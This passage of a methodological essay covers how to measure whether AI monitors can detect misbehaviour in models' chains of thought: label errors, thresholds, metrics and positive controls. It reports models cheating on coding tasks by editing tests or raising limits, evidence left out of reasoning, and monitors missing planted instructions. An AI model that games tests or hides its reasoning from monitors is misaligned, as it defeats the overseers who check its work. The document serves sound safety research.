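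Comparisons between studies must also account for different filters. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) sets its floor at 5%, while OpenAI uses 10%. Bürger and colleagues require an effect of more than 8 percentage points, estimated from 1,000 chains of thought per condition. One study may score lower only because its filter let in more problems with weak effects.

### Problems with few solution paths

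The second method treats a correct answer as evidence of how the model reached it. In one of the critics' examples, the model has to count the steps from 22 to 1 when each step halves an even number, or triples an odd number and adds one. A model that answers correctly should have gone through 11, 34, 17 and so on, so the monitor looks for those values in the chain of thought.

This works well for a sequence that a program can generate. For difficult mathematics or science, experts have to list every valid solution in advance, and they may overlook one. If a model finds an unlisted solution and explains it clearly, the monitor would still record a miss because it is checking for the listed steps. This error makes the reasoning look less monitorable than it is, and it is presumably more likely with more capable models.

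Wrong answers can't be used as clean cases, because the model may have tried a listed path and made a mistake. These tasks can therefore be used to measure a detection rate but not a false positive rate.

### Tasks whose outcome reveals the behaviour

The third method comes closest to measuring what a developer wants to know, since the behaviour it labels can be real misconduct. In OpenAI's "impossible" coding tasks, a model has to write a program that meets a limit on its length or running time. The limit is supposed to be impossible to meet, so a run that passes every test must involve cheating, such as editing the tests.

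OpenAI sets the length limits by dividing the length of a reference solution by a random factor between 5 and 15. This assumes that the reference solution is already close to as short as possible, but people write reference solutions to be readable, with long variable names and plenty of spacing. In one task, the reference was 1,317 characters long and the limit was 96. The task only requires adding the first number in a list to the two smallest of the rest, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution in 93 characters. If a monitor correctly called this run honest, the evaluation would count that as a miss.

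A stricter version of the tasks tells the model not to modify the tests and sets tighter limits, with factors of 10 to 25 for length. That makes an honest pass less likely but creates a different ambiguity. When one limit was 20 characters, the model decided this had to be a mistake, raised the limit in the test file to 2,000 characters, and wrote a working program of reasonable length. The critics lean towards calling this cheating but don't think it is clear-cut. They would have preferred the model to report the problem and ask what to do, but the task doesn't offer that option.

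To find out how often such cases arise, the critics recreated the tasks from OpenAI's instructions and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempt each one five times.

| Limit | Tasks | Runs | Runs that passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 50 | 250 | 24 (9.6%) |
| Length, with the warning | 50 | 250 | 10 (4.0%) |
| Running time | 25 | 125 | 24 (19.2%) |
| Running time, with the warning | 25 | 125 | 14 (11.2%) |

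One of them then read all 72 passing runs and sorted them into genuine solutions, cheats with a reasonable justification, and cheats with a bad justification or none. All 14 passes in the last row were genuine solutions, but OpenAI's rule labels them all as cheats.

The critics scored a monitor, again DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under progressively narrower definitions of cheating. On both sets of length tasks, its score, which combines the two error rates, rose by about 17 percentage points between the broadest definition (every passing run) and the narrowest (only cheats without a good justification), even though the transcripts and the monitor's verdicts were the same. On the running-time tasks without the warning, the monitor labeled every passing run honest and scored zero under every definition.

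These figures come from one model, a few dozen passing runs and one person's judgement of what counts as a good excuse. That is too little evidence to correct anyone else's results, but it does show that a label error can be as large as the differences between models that people use these evaluations to measure.

Labels are more reliable when researchers plant the opportunity to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) put the reference solution and the hidden tests in a folder that the agent could open, in each of 89 programming and system-administration tasks, and used software to record every access to those files. Each recorded access certainly happened, but an agent that cheats in some other way leaves no record. The flagged runs are therefore good for measuring a monitor's detection rate, but the unflagged runs are less reliable for measuring its false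 positive rate, because a monitor that correctly spots an unplanned cheat would be counted as raising a false alarm.

Knowing for certain what a model did doesn't settle whether it was misconduct. In one run without any added warning, Claude Opus 5 read a test file containing the reference solution, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without it. A monitor could reasonably classify this behavior as honest, and the evaluation would count that as a miss.

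The choice of tasks also changes what counts as cheating. Roth and colleagues tested four of their models on two other benchmarks. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, and on at most 2% in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench. A detection rate from one of these benchmarks is a poor guide to the rate on another.

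### Which true cases belong in the denominator

Even with correct labels, evaluators still have to choose which true cases to count. If an agent types a command that overwrites the tests, a monitor that can see the agent's actions can catch it without reading the reasoning. Such catches provide no evidence about the chain of thought. If they are counted, a high detection rate no longer puts a reliable lower bound on the readable share r, because the monitor may have found its evidence outside the reasoning.

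Only reasoning-dependent cases, which nobody can detect from the actions alone, test the chain of thought. In an invented example, a study pools these cases with ones that can be detected from the actions. Each of three models has 200 true cases, and the same monitor reads the full transcripts.

| | Visible in the actions: caught | Reasoning-dependent: caught | Pooled detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
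| Model A | 147 of 150 (98%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 93.5% |
| Model B | 147 of 150 (98%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 78.5% |
| Model C | 49 of 50 (98%) | 120 of 150 (80%) | 84.5% |

The rate on reasoning-dependent cases is 60 points lower for model B than for model A, but the pooled rate is only 15 points lower. Model C's pooled rate is 9 points below model A's because model C cheats more often in ways that the actions don't reveal, even though the monitor does equally well on both models in each column. The pooled rates alone would make models B and C look similar.

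Real collections can be just as lopsided. *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) found that the actions revealed the cheating in about 77% of its cheating runs, so the pooled rate gave little information about the roughly 23% that an action-only monitor missed.

To separate the two kinds, an investigator needs an action-only baseline. The investigator gives a monitor the same transcripts with the reasoning removed, keeps the false positive rate the same, and records which true cases the monitor misses. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of 3,632 runs in which agents exploited flawed programming tasks, includes stripped transcripts for such experiments.

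The action-only monitor used as the baseline has to be strong. A weak one will miss commands that plainly reveal the cheat, and those cases will end up in the reasoning-dependent group, where they raise the detection rate again. The group also should not be limited to cases the full-transcript monitor caught, because that monitor's detection rate would then be 100% by construction.

Evidence in the actions can't inflate the pooled rate of a monitor that reads only the chain of thought. The split is still worth reporting, because a miss matters less when the actions would have exposed the behaviour anyway.

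Monitor accuracy can also vary with the source of the data. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as monitors on cheating data from several sources. The best were over 93% accurate overall. The four strongest monitors that covered every source were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of long tool-using runs than on the rest, and their detection rates were 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. The datasets also differ in length, type of cheating and label quality, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause. The paper records whether each label came from human review, a model's judgement or a fixed rule, so readers can check whether the misses are concentrated among the least reliable type of label.

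### Auditing a sample of misses

Reading a few dozen transcripts by hand will expose most of these problems. Bürger and colleagues used a model to judge whether each chain of thought relied on a given fact about a patient or athlete. They first labelled 30 chains of thought by hand, and the model's labels matched 93% to 95% of their 498 labels. Then, for every monitoring failure they planned to report, they read ten randomly chosen chains of thought in which the model had found no reliance on the fact, and they agreed with the model every time. This check makes it unlikely that monitor errors produced the failures. It can't confirm that the fact influenced any particular run, because their method establishes influence only for groups of runs.

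A fuller audit, for behaviour that a person can recognise in a single run, could go as follows.

1. Write down what counts as the behaviour before reading anything, and include rulings on borderline cases, such as a model that raises a limit it takes for a typing error.
2. Draw misses at random from each combination of task and model, along with a similar number of catches. Shuffle them so that the reader can't tell which is which.
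3. Show the reader the task, the actions and the output, but not the chain of thought or the monitor's verdict. Ask whether the behaviour occurred, and allow "can't tell" as an answer. Have a second person read some of the same runs, and report how often the two agree.
4. For each confirmed case, note whether the actions alone gave it away, and compare the answer with the action-only baseline.
5. Only then show the chain of thought. Ask the reader to copy out the passage that reveals the behaviour, or to record that there isn't one. Technical reasoning may call for an expert reader.
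6. Estimate the share of wrong labels among the misses and among the catches, and recalculate the detection rate.

Step 3 can't give a conclusive result for an individual run with hints. The reader can still check that the model gave the answer the hint suggested and that the hint had a clear effect on answers to that problem. OpenAI's sandbagging results had problems with both.

Suppose a study has 200 labelled cheats and the monitor caught 120 of them, a detection rate of 60%. Auditors read 40 of the 80 misses and find that 12 were honest runs. They also read 40 of the 120 catches and find 2 honest runs. Extrapolating to all 200 cases gives 24 wrong labels among the misses and 6 among the catches, which leaves 114 real catches out of 170 real cheats, or 67%. Correcting only the misses would have given 68%, which is slightly too high because the catches would still include honest runs. Because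 the sample is small, finding 12 wrong labels in 40 misses is compatible with a true error rate among the misses of about 18% to 45%. Allowing for that uncertainty alone, the corrected detection rate is between about 64% and 72%.

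## Thresholds, calibration and the choice of metric

Even with correct labels, a detection rate depends on the threshold. Many monitors give each transcript a suspicion score, perhaps from 0 to 10, and a transcript counts as flagged if its score is at or above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cheating and flags more honest runs, even though the monitor and the text stay the same.

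### Separation and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people perceive faint stimuli, describes a detector with two numbers. The separation, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average score of a true case and the average score of a clean one, in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas for estimating both from a detection rate D and a false positive rate f:

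d′ = z(D) − z(f)

criterion = −½ × [z(D) + z(f)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is about 1.64. A positive criterion means that the detector is reluctant to flag. (Many papers call d′ "sensitivity", which is confusing because that is also a name for the detection rate.)

Dong and colleagues tested whether models call a software tool when they should, and their results show why one number isn't enough. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. Although they distinguished the two kinds of example about equally well, Gemma needed to be corrected toward more calls and Phi toward fewer.

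Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for clean transcripts and 2 for cheating transcripts, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Then d′ is 2.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 64% |
| 1.28 | 10% | 76% |

All three rows describe the same monitor reading the same text. A study that allows 10% false positives will report about twice the detection rate of one that allows 1%.

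Suppose the monitor also reads transcripts from a second model, which writes in a drier style, with fewer exclamations and less talk of "hacks". All of these transcripts, clean and cheating, score 0.5 lower. A third model writes in the original style but leaves out more of the evidence, so only its cheating transcripts score 0.5 lower.

| Model and threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate | d′ |
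|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold 1.64 | 5% | 64% | 2 |
| Drier model, threshold 1.64 | 1.6% | 44% | 2 |
| Drier model, threshold 1.14 | 5% | 64% | 2 |
| Model that omits evidence, threshold 1.64 | 5% | 44% | 1.5 |

At the original model's threshold, both of the other models have a detection rate of 44%. The drier model's false positive rate has also fallen, which shows that its scores have shifted on clean transcripts as well as on those the monitor should flag. Setting a new threshold on the drier model's own clean transcripts brings its detection rate back to 64%. Recalibration doesn't change the detection rate for the model that omits evidence, because its scores on clean transcripts did not change.

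A change in threshold alone can't explain a fall in d′, but the fall doesn't show that the transcripts contain less evidence. Cheating transcripts would also score lower if all the evidence were there but the monitor had trouble following it.

### Does style really move the threshold?

The uniform shift of 0.5 is invented, but there is experimental evidence that presentation alone can have a similar effect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations were correct and others broke exactly one of the user's requirements, in which case the reviews shown always included one that revealed the problem. The researchers varied only the accompanying account of how an assistant had reached its choice, from no account to a long list of claimed checks.

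| Account shown | Bad recommendations rejected | Good recommendations rejected | Accuracy | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four brief steps | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed checks | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed checks, with a false one for bad recommendations | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The longer accounts made the checkers reject more good work but did not make them miss more bad work. Accuracy alone would have made this look like a loss of ability. The effect was concentrated in three open-weight models. One of them, Qwen3-Next-80B, went from rejecting 58% of good recommendations to 96%, while two versions of Claude Opus went only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

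These figures are for reviews that didn't name the restaurant. Naming it cut false alarms substantially, but false alarms still rose as the accounts grew longer in the three open-weight models.

The experiment differs from chain-of-thought monitoring in that the accounts came from templates and the evidence was never hidden. Detection was also so close to 100% that d′ depended heavily on a statistical correction for extreme rates. Still, the experiment shows that the amount of procedural detail in a text can change how readily a model flags it, even when the underlying facts are the same. Researchers comparing a wordy model with a terse one should therefore not assume that the same threshold is equally strict for both.

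### Unequal spread

The formula for d′ assumes that clean and cheating scores are equally spread out, which may not be true. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured how well three small language models' probabilities separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The scores for right answers, which correspond to the signal, were roughly 1.2 to 1.9 times as spread out as those for wrong answers. Suspicion scores are a different kind of measurement, but there is no particular reason to expect their spreads to be closer to equal.

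If cheating scores in the example had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the formula would give a d′ of 2.16 at a 1% false positive rate and 1.64 at a 10% rate. Two identical models measured at different thresholds would then appear to differ in separation. Comparing detection rates at the same false positive rate avoids this problem because it assumes nothing about the shape of the score distributions.

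### When a common threshold is right

Calibrating the threshold separately for each model is the right way to test whether one model's reasoning is harder to monitor than another's. But a company that sends transcripts from several models to one alarm with one threshold needs to know how well that setup works. The alarm will catch 44% of the drier model's cheating, rather than the 64% it could catch with a threshold calibrated for that model. A common threshold is also realistic when a new model goes into service before anyone has collected clean transcripts from it.

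*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared several statistical methods for stopping unsafe output while a model is still writing. It concluded that calibrating one threshold and applying it throughout the response was simple and effective, although its performance was limited by the quality of the underlying score.

A developer that uses a common threshold should report the result as the performance of its alarm. If it also reports the rates with thresholds calibrated separately for each model, readers can see how much of the difference between models would disappear with a change of threshold, which in the example is all 20 points.

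### Too few clean transcripts

To set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate, an investigator scores some clean transcripts and picks the score that flags 5% of them. With 100 clean transcripts, the threshold is the fifth-highest score, which varies a lot from sample to sample. In 95% of such samples, the true false positive rate will be between 1.6% and 9.9%. At those rates, the example monitor detects 45% and 76% of cheating, so two studies that follow the same procedure could differ by 30 points by chance. With 1,000 clean transcripts, the corresponding range of detection rates is 59% to 68%.

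A developer that wants a guarantee can set the threshold more cautiously. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the smallest number m of independent clean cases that allows confidence 1 − δ that the false positive rate is at most α:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For 95% confidence in a 5% limit, m is 59, because if a threshold flagged 5% of clean cases, the chance that 59 clean cases would all stay below it would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A 10% limit requires 29 clean cases and a 1% limit requires 299.

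With the bare minimum of clean cases, the only threshold that qualifies is the highest clean score, which is stricter than necessary. It flags about 1.7% of clean cases on average, and at that rate the example monitor detects 45% of cheating instead of 64%. In one of Gao's four tests, only 23 clean cases were available, and the procedure set no threshold. If it had set one high enough to flag nothing, the reported false positive rate could have been zero, which would have looked like a success.

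The clean cases have to be independent, so 60 runs of the same task don't count as 60 cases. Some monitors score each step of a run and flag the run if any step crosses the threshold, which makes longer runs more likely to be flagged. Gao points out that a 5% false positive rate per step becomes 40% over ten steps if the steps are independent. Even at 1% per step, a model that takes 5 steps would have about 5% of its honest runs flagged, and a model that takes 20 would have 18%. The threshold should therefore be set on the highest step score in each run, separately for each model.

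### Clean transcripts unlike the test

A large calibration set doesn't help if its requests differ from those the monitor is used on. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set the thresholds of several safety monitors to flag 1% of harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of chats. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless requests from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. After recalibration on LMSYS-Chat-1M, one monitor, WildGuard, missed 258 of 344 test requests, up from 177.

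Gao found a similar mismatch with monitors that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. The monitors were meant to detect when an agent obeys instructions planted in a tool's output. Thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases.

The best clean transcripts come from the same model doing the same tasks honestly. These are harder to get in tests with hints, because only the easy runs without the hint are certainly clean. A threshold set on those runs alone is likely to flag too many of the hinted runs in which the model ignored the hint. Investigators should hold back some clean transcripts from the test tasks and report the false positive rate that the threshold actually produced on them.

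### Coarse and bunched scores

A monitor that scores in whole numbers from 0 to 10 offers only a few thresholds, and most transcripts may get one of just two or three scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that when language models rate the quality of answers, their scores bunch near the top of the scale, often tie, and change with the random seed. Suspicion scores may bunch elsewhere on the scale, but ties limit the choice of threshold wherever they occur.

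Suppose a monitor scores 2% of clean transcripts and 50% of cheating ones at 8 or higher, and 8% of clean transcripts and 74% of cheating ones at 7 or higher. No threshold gives a 5% false positive rate. If one study uses a threshold of 8 and another uses 7, their detection rates will differ by 24 percentage points.

The Neyman–Pearson rule, which *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* describes, is a standard way to deal with ties. It maximises detection under a limit on false alarms, and it flags a random fraction of the cases that fall exactly on the threshold. Flagging every transcript that scores 8 or more and half of those that score 7 gives a false positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 62%. To compare models, the investigator can calculate these expected rates without flagging transcripts at random in a live system.

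It's better to get finer scores in the first place. A language model that answers "7" may have given 7 a 60% probability and 8 a 40% probability, for an average of 7.4. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that two different assessments can have the same most likely score but different averages.

Finer scores help only if they tend to differ between correct and incorrect judgments. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-Next-80B's stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. No threshold on that confidence would have removed many of the mistakes. Gemma-3-27B's confidence was more useful, averaging 75.6 for wrong rejections and 91.3 for correct acceptances.

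### Which metric to use

Published studies often combine the two error rates into one number, and the choice of formula affects what the number can reveal. The main options are:

- Accuracy is the share of all transcripts that the monitor classifies correctly.
- F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are true cases. It is twice their product divided by their sum.
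- The geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, or g-mean, is the square root of the detection rate times the true negative rate. OpenAI reports its square, g-mean², which in the simplest case is just the product.
- The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.
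- The partial area covers only the part of that curve with low false positive rates. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average detection rate there.

The table applies them to the original example, with d′ at 2 throughout. Only the frequency of cheating and the threshold change.

| Metric | Half of runs cheat, 5% false positives | 1% of runs cheat, 5% false positives | Half of runs cheat, 1% false positives |
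|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| g-mean² | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Average detection below 5% false positives | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Accuracy and F1 are poor choices for comparing models that misbehave at different rates, because both change with the frequency of cheating, and in opposite directions. The 95% accuracy in the middle column is below the 99% that a monitor would get by flagging nothing.

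The blog post *CoT monitorability* (2026) makes this argument with five imaginary models. A monitor catches 99% of each model's cheating and clears 99% of its honest runs, so all five are equally monitorable, but their rates of cheating range from 90% down to 1%. F1 is at least 0.99 for the model that cheats most and only 0.66 for the one that cheats least. (The post gives 0.33 for the latter, but its own formula yields 0.66.) By F1, the model that cheats least therefore seems the hardest to monitor. Precision still matters in deployment, where it determines how reviewers spend their time. In the middle column of the table, only 11% of the flagged runs are real cheats.

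The g-mean doesn't depend on how often the model cheats, but it does depend on the threshold. In the comparison with the drier model, g-mean² falls from 0.61 to 0.44 at the common threshold and returns to 0.61 after recalibration. The g-mean also doesn't distinguish missed cheating from false alarms. In the blog post's example, a monitor that catches 64% of cheating with no false alarms has the same g-mean as one that catches 80% and raises false alarms on 20% of honest cases.

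AUROC can't be distorted by a badly placed threshold, but it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. The three monitors below all have an AUROC of 0.92 and differ only in whether the clean or the cheating scores are more spread out.

| Spread of scores | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% | Average detection below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating scores twice as spread out | 66% | 78% | 71% |
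| Equal | 37% | 64% | 48% |
| Clean scores twice as spread out | 7% | 45% | 22% |

Gao's results show this in practice. On one benchmark, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 detected 64% of true cases at its 5% setting, while on another, a monitor with a lower AUROC of 0.935 detected 72%. In the test with planted instructions, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of the 38 true cases at the 5% setting. Part of that last gap arises because Gao calculated the AUROC over single attempts but set the alarm for groups of ten.

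The partial area under the ROC curve measures performance at low false positive rates without relying on a single threshold. But it needs many clean transcripts. With 100, only five scores determine the whole range below 5%.

### Scores with the same name

Papers that report g-mean² don't all calculate it in the same way. For tests with hints, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) follows OpenAI's formula:

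g-mean² = detection score × √(true negative rate without the hint × true negative rate with the hint)

The detection score is the capped ratio F / a, and the last term covers hinted runs in which the model didn't give the hinted answer. Keeping the two true negative rates separate stops a monitor from scoring well just by clearing the easy runs without a hint. Fu and colleagues use only the rate with the hint. If the detection score is 80% and the true negative rates are 98% without the hint and 70% with it, the formula with both rates gives 0.66 and Fu and colleagues' formula gives 0.56.

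Another score leaves out false positives. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of models that run text through the same layers repeatedly, uses a "monitorability score" from the MonitorBench benchmark. This is the capped detection score alone, so a monitor that flags everything gets a perfect 1, compared with 0 on g-mean².

A composite metric can also be calculated from very little data. In one condition of *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), there were only 15 clean runs with the influence present, and the monitor flagged all of them, so the true negative rate was zero (95% interval 0% to 20.4%). The paper sensibly reports no g-mean² for this condition. It would have been zero with this rate and 0.82 with the true negative rate from a related condition.

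The same study shows why it helps to look at the components of the composite. In one setting, making the influence explicit instead of implicit raised the detection rate but lowered the true negative rate, leaving the two composites nearly equal at 0.486 and 0.496. In two other settings, the composites were low under implicit influence because the monitor rarely flagged anything, which kept the detection rate low.

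### What to report

For a comparison between models, the most useful result is each model's detection rate at one or two fixed false positive rates, such as 1% and 5%, with thresholds set on that model's own clean transcripts. Some further details allow a reader to check it:

- the false positive rate on clean transcripts that played no part in setting the threshold;
- the numbers of true and clean cases, and how many separate problems they come from;
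- the rates at a common threshold, if a deployment uses one;
- the exact formula and components of any composite score;
- the suspicion scores themselves, or the full ROC curve, so that others can try different thresholds.

Some monitors answer only yes or no, so the investigator has no threshold to adjust. The investigator can ask for a numerical score instead, or report both the false positive and false negative rates and draw no strong conclusion from a small difference in detection rates when the false positive rates also differ. Correcting a rate for a monitor's known errors is a separate step.

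All of these rates need confidence intervals. If a monitor catches 64 of 100 independent cheating runs, the 95% interval is about 54% to 73%, without accounting for uncertainty in the threshold. Guan and colleagues report a score for tests without hints when there are as few as three true cases. A monitor that caught all three would have a detection rate of 100%, but the 95% interval would extend down to about 44%.

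The usual formulas understate uncertainty when the same problem is run more than once. The study of efficient reasoning training uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws problems at random with replacement, draws runs within each problem, recalculates the score, and repeats the process many times. To include uncertainty in the threshold, the investigator should also resample the clean calibration transcripts and reset the threshold in each round. When two models attempt the same problems, each round should use the same draw of problems for both and record the difference between their detection rates. The spread of those differences gives an interval for the difference between the models.

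## Bringing the monitor to full strength and measuring its own miss rate

A good threshold can't fix a monitor that checks for the wrong thing. Before attributing misses to the model's reasoning, an investigator should get the best possible performance from the monitor (monitor elicitation), then measure how often it still misses evidence known to be there. The transcripts stay the same throughout.

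### Strengthening the monitor

The easiest improvement is to state precisely which behaviour the monitor should look for. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on simulated agent conversations in which a tool's output contained a planted malicious instruction. The agent obeyed the instruction in the harmful runs and ignored it in the clean ones, so only its response separated the two groups. A Gemma 4 monitor had an AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing, when asked about the combined intent of everything in the conversation, and 0.985 when asked about the agent's current action.

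The monitor's instructions should therefore describe what the model must have done or decided, and include the label audit's rulings on borderline cases. The monitor also needs to know what the task allowed, such as whether the agent had permission to edit the tests. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) recovered 21% to 32% of each type of monitor failure by adding automatically generated analysis hints to transcripts of agents' actions.

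The next step is to provide worked examples, which should come from problems outside the test set and include both true cases and clean transcripts that look suspicious.

A larger reasoning budget helps a monitor follow a long argument, but it can't make up for a question that doesn't suit the threat. Pramod and colleagues also tried a monitor that estimated the probability of a harmful goal from the user's messages and the tool outputs. Asking it to reason step by step raised its AUROC on planted instructions only from 0.51 to 0.59. On attacks that split a harmful job into innocent-looking requests, where the question did suit the threat, the AUROC rose from 0.945 to 0.958.

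The investigator can also score each transcript several times and average the results, which reduces random variation and gives a finer-grained result than a single whole-number score. Fine-tuning the monitor on labelled transcripts is best left until last, because it needs the most data and can teach the monitor to rely on accidental features of that data.

Any of these changes can make the monitor more or less likely to flag, so the investigator should reset the threshold after each one and compare versions at the same false positive rate.

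### When to stop tuning

The investigator should tune the monitor on transcripts excluded from the final measurement. Otherwise the prompt will gradually fit the peculiarities of the test cases, and the monitor's measured detection rate will be too high. If the study compares several models, the tuning set should include transcripts from all of them, so that the monitor isn't tuned to only one of them.

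Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, measured how well monitors perform after tuning. They generated 2,000 artificial agent runs for tuning and kept a more realistic set of 7,500 runs for testing. They tried 15 prompts with each of three models and chose the combinations that did best on the artificial runs. On the test runs, these monitors scored 0.85 and 0.87 on the partial area under the ROC curve below a 20% false positive rate, where guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

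Further prompt rewriting, by hand or by automatic optimisation, mostly left the test results unchanged or made them worse, though manual refinement produced a significant gain when the researchers tuned on one of their two sets of artificial runs. After three rounds, fixing one kind of mistake tended to create another. In a smaller trial with Kimi K2.6, choosing among the 15 prompts raised the score by 0.19 over an untuned prompt, and neither further prompt work nor fine-tuning improved it significantly.

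These monitors received only the agents' actions, so monitors of written reasoning may plateau at a different point. The fine-tuning trial also tested only one model and one training setup. Still, it makes sense to try a varied set of prompts first, continue only while scores on held-out transcripts improve by more than their uncertainty, and then freeze the prompt before scoring the test set.

### Why a recovered miss says nothing against the text

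Suppose a monitor with a vague prompt catches 45 of 100 true cases, and with a better prompt it catches the same 45 and 15 more at the same false positive rate. The transcripts are the same, so if the monitor can cite the evidence in each of the 15, that evidence was already readable when the first prompt missed it, and counting those cases as obfuscated would have been wrong. The investigator should check the cited passages, because a few of the new flags may be lucky guesses.

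The 40 cases that both prompts missed may contain no usable evidence, or they may contain evidence that this monitor can't find under any prompt. Strengthening the monitor reduces the number of unexplained misses, but it doesn't show which explanation applies to those that remain.

A low detection rate is more informative when researchers have tried to rule out a weak monitor. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* gave the monitor the full chain of thought and a description of the exact influence to look for. It also re-scored three of its four settings with two other models and two differently structured prompts. A deployed monitor wouldn't know so exactly what to look for, so this kind of setup is better for estimating the readable share than for predicting performance in deployment.

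### What monitors miss in plain text

A monitor's miss rate can be high even when the model writes everything down clearly. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tested eight monitors on 237 solutions to 79 difficult physics questions. Three models wrote the solutions in numbered steps, under instructions to be thorough and explicit. A panel of AI models looked for the first false step in every solution, and physicists independently did the same for 174 of them. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side proposed which label. In the final labels, 130 solutions were clean, 83 had a wrong final answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the steps.

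The researchers varied what the monitors knew about the answer:

| What the monitor saw | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The problem and the whole solution | 0.637 |
| The same, plus the reference answer, described as unverified | 0.712 |
| The same, plus the reference answer, described as correct | 0.796 |
| The solution one step at a time, without the reference answer | 0.614 |

In another condition, the monitor received its first verdict and the correct answer, and could revise the verdict. In a matching control, it was asked to reconsider without the answer, to separate the effect of seeing the answer from the effect of being asked twice.

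Without the reference answer, the monitors caught 62% of the flawed solutions on average and wrongly flagged 35% of the clean ones. The errors they missed were false statements in ordinary language and mathematics, and no model had tried to hide them. The readable share was 100% for a reader who knew enough physics, so the 38% miss rate reflects the monitors' weakness rather than obfuscation.

That 38% doesn't carry over directly to monitoring for misconduct. Checking a derivation is harder than noticing a sentence where a model writes that it will cheat. Some of the misses may also be labelling errors, since the physicists and the AI panel agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. The average also covers very different monitors. The best, Claude Fable 5, caught 73% of the flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones.

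DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged almost every solution, including about 82% of the clean ones when it judged one step at a time and about 92% when it saw whole solutions. In the stepwise test, a single flagged step was enough to flag the whole solution, so longer solutions were more likely to be falsely flagged. The monitor also couldn't see later steps, so the slightly lower average of 0.614 has more than one possible cause.

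Context should be supplied to monitors with caution, because giving them the correct answer apparently helped them check the conclusion but not the argument. With the correct answer, their detection rate rose by 30 percentage points on solutions with a wrong answer. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a flawed argument, it changed by −8 points, with a 95% interval from −20 to +3.

The researchers then took solutions with wrong answers and told the monitor that each wrong answer was correct. Flagging fell by 66 points compared with giving the monitor the true answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact error without being given an answer, and in 55% of these it now passed the solution. Context given to a monitor therefore has to be accurate, and a study of how well monitors read reasoning should include a condition without the answer.

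### Positive controls

An investigator can estimate a monitor's miss rate in a particular study by using positive controls, which are transcripts known to contain plain evidence of the behaviour. If the monitor flags 75 of 100 positive controls, its estimated catch rate c is 75% and its estimated miss rate is 25%.

Other fields use the same check before they report that something is absent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models' internal workings, planted signals in a real model, with correct readings of about 2 and above 3. The researchers trusted their measuring procedure only after it returned 2.00 and 4.00. If it had missed the planted signals, its failure to find a natural one would not have been evidence that none existed.

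Suppose the monitor that scored 75% on the controls also flags 60 of 100 real cases, so D is 60%. Using D = r × c, the readable share is

r = D / c = 0.60 / 0.75 = 80%

So about 80 of the 100 real cases contained readable evidence, and the monitor caught 60 of them. Of the 40 cases it missed, about 20 had readable evidence that the monitor overlooked, and about 20 had no readable evidence.

If the monitor also flags unreadable cases at a rate f, the readable share becomes

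r = (D − f) / (c − f)

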